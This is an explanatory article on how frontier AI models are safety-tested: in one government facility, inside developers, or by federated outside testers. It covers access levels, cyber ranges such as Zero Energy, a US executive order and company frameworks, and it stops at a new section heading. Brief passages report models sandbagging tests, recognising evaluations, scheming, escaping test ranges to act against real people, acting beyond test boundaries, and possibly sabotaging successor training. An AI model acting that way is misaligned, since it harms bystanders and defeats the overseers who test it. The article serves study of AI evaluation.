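# Centralized and Federated Testing of AI Systems for Safety

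## What AI safety testing needs, and who controls each part

AI safety testing checks AI models for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, before or after release. Each evaluation, or test, is a structured trial of what a model can do or how it behaves. Most testing covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which only a handful of companies build. Developers use the results to decide whether a model is fit for release and which safeguards it needs, and governments use them to track what the technology makes possible. Researchers and officials disagree about whether tests should run in one shared facility, inside the companies that build the models, or at many outside organisations that use common methods.

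Tests differ in what they measure. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) separates tests of dangerous capability, such as whether a model can automate a cyberattack, from tests of propensity, such as whether it deceives people or sabotages its task. It also includes tests of safeguards, in which someone tries to get round the model's refusals, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out harmful tasks.

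Some methods of testing AI systems take much more labor than others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published before February 2025 (when it was still called the AI Safety Institute), describes several methods. In the quickest, the model answers a set of questions and a second model grades the answers against experts' marking schemes. In others, the model carries out a long task with software tools, or specialists probe it by hand. The institute warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, and it considered the science too young for any test to certify a system as safe.

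### The parts of a test

Testing requires access to a model, and the developers of most frontier models decide who gets it. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let others send prompts through an application programming interface (API). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Black-box access lets a tester send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model, including the ability to train it further. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes testers less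 likely to miss a dangerous ability but creates more ways for trade secrets and weights to leak.

The version of the model matters as much as the depth of access. A model that refuses to write attack code will fail a hacking test even if it can write it, and a criminal who gets past the refusal will discover the ability that the tester missed. AISI therefore asked developers for a "helpful only" version, without the training that produces refusals, and a way to switch other safeguards on and off. Governments can also interfere with access. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, and it reversed that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

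The questions and the answer key determine what a score means. If they enter a model's training data, the model can score well from memory without any gain in ability. This is called contamination. In a held-out test, the tester keeps the questions and answers from the developers. Keeping the questions secret is difficult when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because every question passes through them. AISI therefore raised the idea of non-logging guarantees, under which the developer promises not to record what the testers send.

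The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and prompts, sets the number of attempts and scores the outcome. Two testers with identical questions can get different scores because one gave the model better tools or more attempts. Scores come out too high if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing. AISI has released its own evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

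Tests of agents, meaning models that take many actions in a row, also need a test range. This is an isolated environment, such as a simulated company network, in which a system can act without reaching the real world. The isolation sometimes fails, as it did when agents in a routine cyber evaluation at AISI took action against real people and organisations. The range also needs to be realistic, because a model may recognise that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

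Computing power limits how many times a tester can repeat a run, and a single success or failure is weak evidence of how a model usually performs. Outside testers who can only use the public version of a model face usage limits, which Charnock and colleagues note may leave them with too few runs for a statistically significant result.

Skilled staff are scarce, and they need time. UK AISI sorted its work into tiers: automated checks that take a few days, a standard round of one to two weeks with some manual work, and an intensive round of several weeks. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside tester, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. By the institute's own estimates, that is enough time for little beyond the lightest tier. Testers also need the developer's staff to take time to explain the model and its safeguards.

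The last requirement is the right to publish the results. Without it, a test can inform the developer's decisions, but customers, rival testers and legislators cannot check the findings. Government testers do not always publish either. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US government's testing body, has stopped publishing its research.

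### Centralized, developer-run and federated testing

A different body can control each of these parts. SpecterOps, a security company, built simulated networks that UK AISI used in its research, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises networks that the company will also host for customers. So one organisation can build a network, another can host it and a third can carry out the test. Scale AI's *first independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement between the data company and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, that divided the work differently. Under the agreement, the government could help create benchmarks, independent firms did the technical testing, and each developer chose whether to share its results with the government.

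"Centralized" and "federated" are therefore the ends of several scales, one for each part of a test. In fully centralized testing, one body holds the tests and runs them for every developer. In developer-run testing, the company that builds a model tests it on its own systems. In federated testing, several organisations run tests on their own systems under some shared rules or methods. These organisations may be developers, outside testers that test models they did not build, or a mixture, so a company that tests its own model can belong to a federation if it follows the shared rules.

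Common rules distinguish a federation from a fragmented group of testers. Suppose that five organisations test the same model and report five different success rates. If they used the same harness, number of attempts and definition of success, the differences come from chance or mistakes, and the testers can track them down. If each organisation chose its own method, nobody can tell whether the results conflict. However, an error in shared scoring software will distort everyone's results. A federation with common software is exposed to such common-mode failures, which affect every user of a shared system at once, and so is a central facility.

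By this standard, present-day testing is fragmented, with some federated elements. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, report that national and private testers do not always share their methods, and that developers' policies range from relative openness to almost no outside access to unreleased models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not specify what this means in practice, and offer their three levels as a common vocabulary. They also cite AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The UK and US government bodies have already jointly assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and an international network of testing bodies met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practice,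 according to AISI.

### One test under three arrangements

To test whether a model can break into a company's network without human help, a tester first needs a network for it to attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes simulated networks with several operating systems, a realistic layout and the kind of defensive tools that real companies install. The harness gives the model hacking tools and a goal, such as reading a file on a protected server. The model issues a command, the network responds, and the model uses the response to choose its next command. The logs record the whole exchange, so testers can see how far the model got and by which route.

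Usually the designers of a range know at least one route through it, because they put it there. A developer that learned this solution could train a model to follow it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that UK AISI left no deliberate route in Zero Energy, its hardest range to date. Both of the OpenAI models in the title still found a way through in every completed run. A range of this type has no solution to guard until the first successful run, but from then on the logs are as sensitive as an answer key.

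Under a centralized arrangement, one facility owns the simulated network and tests every developer's model on it. The developer can either give the facility a copy of the weights, which the facility must then protect from theft, or keep the weights and provide access through an API. With an API, each response from the network goes to the developer's servers as part of a prompt, and each command comes back as the model's output. A developer that logged this traffic could reconstruct much of the network and all of a successful attack. To keep both secret, the facility must rely on the developer's promise not to log the traffic.

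Zero Energy comes fairly close to this arrangement. UK AISI ran the test on its own range with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute expects to test other companies' models in future. Until it publishes those results, the range allows comparisons only among OpenAI's models.

If the developer runs the test, one company controls every part of it. Its staff can test the newest model with full access to the internals, on a network the company has built or rented, and the weights never leave the company. The company also knows the solution to the test. Only its internal rules keep the network and the logs out of the next model's training data, and outsiders learn only what it chooses to tell them.

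In a federated arrangement, several testers each run the test on their own machines under one protocol. The protocol would fix the model's tools and starting point, the number of attempts, what counts as a successful break-in and the format of the logs. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) provides much of what the testers need: an open set of simulated networks, with shared software that sets them up, runs the model, collects the records and checks the evidence that an attack worked. Because the networks are open, any tester can repeat another's experiment, but any developer can also study the networks in advance. Testers who want secrecy can instead build private networks to a common specification. They must then show that the networks are equally hard before they compare scores, and each of them needs its own agreement with each developer on access and logging.

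| Who holds it | Centralized | Developer-run | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer, which opens an API, or the facility, if it receives the weights | The developer | Usually the developer, which opens an API to each tester |
| The network | The facility | The developer, or a contractor that hosts it | Each tester, to a common specification |
| The solution | The facility | The developer | Each tester, or everyone if the network is open |
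| The logs | The facility, and the developer if it records API traffic | The developer | Each tester, in a common format, and the developer if it records API traffic |

### Who tests frontier models in late 2026

Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta test their own models and bring in outside testers. UK AISI tests models and advises on good practice, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it does not seek to mandate requirements. The American counterpart is CAISSI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Under its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it agreed with Microsoft, Google and xAI to test their models before release, as did UK AISI, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in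 handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides exclusive data for grading models, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The White House oversees a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Among the private testers that Hurel and colleagues list, the non-profit METR measures how well models carry out substantial tasks, Apollo Research looks for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend), the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on safety and security audits, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. Larger contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate AI systems for their clients, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside the scramble for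 trusted AI cops*.

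## The case for one test facility run by government

No government runs a facility that tests every frontier model. UK AISI comes closest, but it does not ask to be the only tester. In its early account of its methods, it argued that the science of testing improves as more groups attempt rigorous tests. Officials and researchers have still made several arguments for government testing that together favour putting the tests in one place.

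One argument for having government run the facility is its access to secret information. To judge whether a model makes an attack easier, a tester needs to know how real attackers work and which steps they currently fail at. AISI notes that detailed work of this kind often requires highly sensitive information about ways to cause harm and the groups that might use them. Intelligence agencies hold such information and cannot readily share it with a private company. This is the only benefit of outside testing on AISI's list that it attributes to state bodies alone.

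Cost and consistency also favour a single facility. A realistic test network takes months to build, and a single facility could test every developer's model on the same one. If five companies each built their own, they would pay for five networks and their scores would be hard to compare. A permanent facility can also repeat a test on each new generation of models. AISI considers repeat tests essential for tracking abilities over time, and it periodically runs its automated tests on public models as a baseline for judging new scores.

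A government tester has no models to sell. AISI says that outside testers in general have no conflict of interest when they check a company's claims or choose which risks to look for. Public funding adds some protection, since a private tester may depend on fees from the companies whose models it tests.

Using one method for all developers is difficult because testers have to try different prompts and tools to draw out a model's full ability, and what suits one model may not suit another. Some models will score below their real ability if all are tested identically, but if testers adapt the method to each model, the scores partly reflect how hard they tried. AISI listed this as an open question, and a central facility faces it as much as any other tester.

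### Earlier American proposals

The idea of a government testbed predates the current concern with frontier models. Around 2022, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed one at NIST, the federal standards agency. The proposal covered AI that government agencies buy to serve the public, such as tools that identify people likely to qualify for benefits. The main problem it addressed was brittleness, when a system works in one setting but fails in another. For example, researchers had found that AI for detecting collapsed lungs was highly accurate at one clinical site but less accurate at another with different patients.

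Under the proposal, an agency would send NIST a packet of information on each model, including its purpose, designer and training data. A team of computer scientists, lawyers, economists and others would then decide how to test that model and write a "report card" on its results, its limits and the ways it might fail. The institute wanted a single facility but rejected a uniform test for all models because their uses differed too much. A uniform test is more practical for frontier models, which are few and can all attempt the same tasks.

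Federal testing of frontier models began with agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not make the test results public and did not include other frontier developers. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, gave agencies some tasks similar to those in the present order. President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025 and returned to government testing about a year and a half later.

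### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Anthropic had announced in April that its Claude Mythos model could find security flaws in widely used software on a scale that alarmed officials. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days with a new model. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing, and the final version allows 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

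The testing arrangement is in Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for models' cyber abilities. The Defense Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the protection of secret government networks. The agencies also settle how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
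2. A developer can approach the government while a model is still in development to find out whether it meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The access comes with rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
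4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

In the text of the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Some news reports instead describe them as a period before public release. The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models.

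The process is only partly voluntary. A developer can refuse to provide access but cannot refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. The order does not explain how the NSA would assess an unreleased model if its developer declined to share it.

This arrangement has some of the advantages of a central facility. The NSA can draw on secret knowledge of how states attack networks, and one benchmark applies to every developer that takes part. But the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify because of that ability. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order provides no new money and does not specify which organisation should do the technical work. It also warns that storing sensitive details about models together in federal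 systems could attract attackers.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until August 1, 2026 to design the voluntary framework for developers. A White House official said it was complete by then, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026), which also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials reviewed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The administration still had not published it on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covered and whether it restricted sharing with foreign governments.

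Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended the briefings or spoke to those who did. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, though one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, appear to be exempt. Officials asked companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they would launch, which makes the results more relevant to the public product but leaves less time to fix problems.

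During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's employees face limits on using it. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. If these accounts are right, the United States has centralized the benchmark and the decision about which models qualify, while several agencies share the work of examining them.

The government started reviewing models before the framework existed. In June it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security. It then worked with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model, according to Forlini. After the action against Anthropic, critics at the Center for American Progress called the programme voluntary in name only.

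Others would keep testing close to government but move it away from the NSA. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models, while federal agencies still make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and experience of classified work, and their contracts restrict work for outside clients, so they do not depend on developers for money. The proposal weakens one argument for a single facility, since it suggests that several bodies with security clearance could use the secret information.

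### How the UK institute works

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports that it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. It tests some of these models before release, with the developers' consent, and others once they are public.

The facility cannot test everything, so in its first year it concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide. Its tests covered chemical and biological misuse, hacking, the ability to act without supervision, effects on society and the strength of safeguards, a much wider range than the American benchmark. It ran quick automated tests first, and specialists then examined surprising or worrying results more slowly.

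The institute's cyber tests began with public "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. These are easy to score but unrealistic. They have little of a real network's complexity and hardly any of the monitoring that defenders use, as Ghanem explained in February 2025, when the institute was moving to networks of its own design.

One of those networks, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences and a deliberate route in. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. By then the institute had few tests left that the best models could fail, and it then designed harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency.

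### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardest of these ranges, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that UK AISI built it with SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The work took five months. The network follows many defensive practices that security specialists recommend, and it has no deliberately planted attack route.

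The institute ran three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards off and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and a fault in the institute's infrastructure cut a twelfth short. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
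| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not previously seen models do this in its ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his team had expected the range to last much longer.

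A setup error gave the models more initial access to the company's internal systems than the designers intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The runs therefore show that the Astra models can take over a well-defended network from inside, but not that they can get in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

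Other features of the range limit what the result shows. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so the test could not measure whether the models would have escaped notice. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search through. The institute regards the scores as a minimum, since better prompts or more time might have raised them.

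The test was relevant to OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber risk, its highest level. A model qualifies for that rating if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. According to Thesis9, UK AISI considers its results evidence for the second condition.

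The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, a few days before OpenAI launched it, and published the results on December 1. OpenAI said it tightened the safeguards for the public version. A government tester with its own range ready can therefore examine a model without delaying its launch, although here the public saw the findings only after the launch.

### What the comparison adds

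Zero Energy is most useful for comparing the three models. They attempted the same network under the same tester, so an easier test cannot explain the change from no successes to success in every run. If the setup error gave all three the same head start, it does not explain the change either, because GPT-5.6 Sol still failed. However, UK AISI cautions that the older model might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

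The range is less useful for judging which Astra model is more reliable. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of winning 12 runs in a row, so perfect scores on 11 and 12 runs cannot distinguish the two. But GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time and about two-fifths of the money.

This would have been harder to see if different organizations had tested each model. Irregular, a private tester, also compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, using its own tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber test rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, though neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, "Elite". On a separate test of complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Both testers found a large improvement, but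 their scales have no common unit. If Irregular had tested only the older model and UK AISI only the newer one, nobody could have said how much of the difference came from the models rather than the tests.

Irregular's results also show that a private company can make this kind of comparison. It needs access to both models and has to keep its tests the same, which a government facility may find easier to do over many years. Even then, results stop being comparable when models become too capable for a test and a harder one replaces it. UK AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference, so the results from April and December cannot be placed on a single scale. A facility can link the old and new results by running some of the same models on both ranges, provided it keeps the old range working and still has access to the models.

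A single tester has a clearer advantage in comparing developers. The UK AI Security Institute ran cyber tests on leading open and closed models and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. Measuring the gap required testing many companies' models by a consistent method for more than a year. The gap also matters for the American framework, which reportedly covers only closed models. If the gap stays the same, cyber abilities that officials review in a closed model will appear within months in models that anyone can download.

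## The case for testing inside the company that builds the model

Government testers often see a model only shortly before launch, after the developer has trained it and perhaps used it for internal research. Defenders of developer-run testing argue that the main tests should therefore take place inside the company.

Supporters of internal testing do not usually want to exclude outsiders. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, argues that outside tests can complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, has accepted part of the case for internal testing. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), it concluded that companies' own tests benefited from better access and were more mature than independent ones at the time.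 It also thought companies' tests were unlikely to be enough by themselves, partly because a company may judge its own work too kindly.

### What the developer can see

A developer already has the model's weights, a version that does not refuse requests, and the computing power to run it many times, all of which an outside tester must ask for. It also has checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training), which can show when an ability appears. Its engineers know how they trained the model and which prompts, tools and settings bring out its best performance.

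The developer can also read the model's reasoning, which the public product may hide. Many models write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It can reveal sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gave several outside testers direct access to chains of thought because some cases of sandbagging or scheming might not be visible anywhere else.

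Other evidence comes from the company's daily work. Developers want to know whether AI is speeding up AI research, since that could make other dangers arrive much sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at the point where AI progress is twice as fast as before and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. If the "effective scale" of models, a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to use information about how much AI has accelerated the company's own research, alongside conventional tests. An outsider with only a simulated network and a set of questions cannot measure that acceleration.

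However, the access argument is partly circular, since outsiders often know less about a model only because its developer shows them less. OpenAI has given some outsiders early checkpoints and models with fewer safeguards, and has promised, where needed, not to retain their data. Developers can reply that each such grant of access makes a leak more likely. OpenAI (2026) also reported in August that its models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two external partners.

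### Harm before release

A test just before release comes too late for some dangers. A thief can steal a model as soon as its weights exist, and can then strip out any safeguards trained into it. The model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it. Anthropic expects that, in the near term, the risk of sabotage by AI will come mostly from systems that AI companies use heavily themselves. Such a system could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. If it planted a flaw in the next model's training code, the flaw would remain even if the first model later passed a test.

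Developers can look for these problems while they are still building the model. Google DeepMind compares checkpoints after each round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, to see whether its abilities have changed materially. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the level of ability it considers critical, which are meant to give enough warning that a model will not pass the critical level before the next full assessment. Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed.

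But companies do not always commit to using this head start. Google DeepMind's framework requires a full assessment of critical abilities before a new frontier model's first external release, and safeguards against misuse only for external releases. For risks from automated research and from models that act against their developers' wishes, the company also reviews high-risk internal use, but does not require that review before further development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies only "in some cases" to internal use.

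The timing argument also supports early testing more than it supports developer control. An outside team with ongoing access to checkpoints could run its tests at the same time as the company's own staff. Developers would have to give that team access much earlier than they usually give it to government testers, and explain an unfinished model that changes from week to week.

### How much a weak test can miss

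An outsider with limited access may conclude that a model is safer than it is. Suppose a model completes a certain attack in one attempt out of ten. A tester who can make only one attempt has a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it needed to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model, since anyone who downloads it can train it further. OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then checked whether it reached the "High" level in the company's own rating system. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and skills for this work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks rather than repeat the experiment themselves. OpenAI changed the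 training process in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting the recommendations it did not adopt.

This is good evidence that some tests need a developer's resources. It doesn't show how much an independent team would have missed, because OpenAI gives no figure for the gap and no such team ran the experiment. The outsiders' corrections also show that the company's first attempt could be improved.

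Better access does not guarantee a better test. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but it began tracking such omissions. OpenAI now treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, as UK AISI does with its Zero Energy scores.

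### How companies turn results into decisions

Developers connect their tests to release decisions through frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and managing severe risks. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, following an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical process in which staff first test whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue.

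OpenAI starts with tests it can run cheaply and often. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability. A high score does not prove the model has it, so the company may then bring in experts or commission more expensive outside tests. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties, while its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

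Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risks from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It therefore separates the steps it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that presents test results, describes its safeguards, and explains its reasons for proceeding.

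Test results do not settle these decisions by themselves. In the same month, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that confidently ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The people who make that judgement work for the company:

| Company | Who decides whether to proceed | What outsiders do |
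|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Review Risk Reports, which is compulsory only in certain cases |
| Google DeepMind | The "appropriate governance function" | Take part "where required or appropriate" |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, whom an internal safety group advises and a board committee can overrule | Give advice or run tests if the company asks |

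Outside analysts have criticised this reliance on the company's own word. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's new reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of DeepMind's latest policy, similarly criticises the policy's use of internal judgement. Anthropic itself thinks the best long-term arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

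### What the frameworks promise about replication

One way to check a company's test is for someone else to run it again. The Frontier Model Forum says this is difficult because the second tester needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, some of which may reveal trade secrets. Repeating every test is also expensive, and the results will vary somewhat anyway because models do not respond identically each time. The forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

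The frameworks leave even this to the company's discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Anthropic (50%) and OpenAI (25%) scored highest on having outsiders replicate their capability tests, but neither firmly committed to it. All twelve scored zero on promising that outside testers could write their reports independently and without suppression.

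These grades measure what a company has put in writing, which may differ from what it does. A company with thorough tests but a vague policy would score badly. A company can also do less than it has promised, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, after saying in its framework that it would share them. Stelling and colleagues also deliberately set a standard well above current industry practice, so a low score does not mean that a company runs few tests.

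Anthropic's policy has since gone further than the version they graded. The July 2026 policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the board, can also request a review. Reviewers who publish their findings may criticise Anthropic's conduct as long as they do not reveal confidential information. This partly answers the complaint about suppression, but the reviewers assess the company's evidence and reasoning, and the policy does not require them to rerun any tests.

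A software trade group told NTIA that forcing companies to publish internal assessments would make the assessments less thorough, because companies would have a reason not to look for problems. This is plausible, but if the assessments stay private, the public has to trust tests that nobody outside the company can examine. Readers of a company's summary cannot tell which results it left out or whether the company changed the test harness. ARC, an AI safety research group, proposed a compromise to NTIA under which a developer that cannot easily or securely give outsiders enough access would state publicly which dangerous abilities it tests for, how it tests for them and what it would do if it found them.

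### What the law requires of developers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of severe, large-scale harm. A company can show that it complies by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), whose signatories accept that testing is integral to the whole life of a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must send the authorities a report on a model's risks before they release the model, and revise the report as those risks change.

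The code also sets requirements for the quality of the tests, which the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities and must match the resources of the people who might misuse it. That may mean giving the model more computing time or better tools, or training it further. A developer that tested only a version that refuses dangerous requests would struggle to meet this standard.

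California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) relies more on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage risks, including those from internal use. They face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. American car makers also certify their own products, but against safety standards that the government writes. The Californian law gives developers considerable freedom to write their own standards, so they can make violations less likely by keeping their commitments vague.

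Both regimes are recent. Marchetti wrote in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* (May 2026) that California's law had taken effect about five months earlier and that EU enforcement would begin in roughly ten weeks, which would be early August.

Only the European code also requires outside testing. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators "in addition to internal model evaluations", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. These evaluators should have access to, for example, the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer can rely on its own tests if the model is comparably safe to one that has already passed, or if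 the developer has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. The second exception could matter a good deal, since the Frontier Model Forum reports that few outside organisations can test frontier models rigorously and securely.

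## The case for many outside testers using common methods

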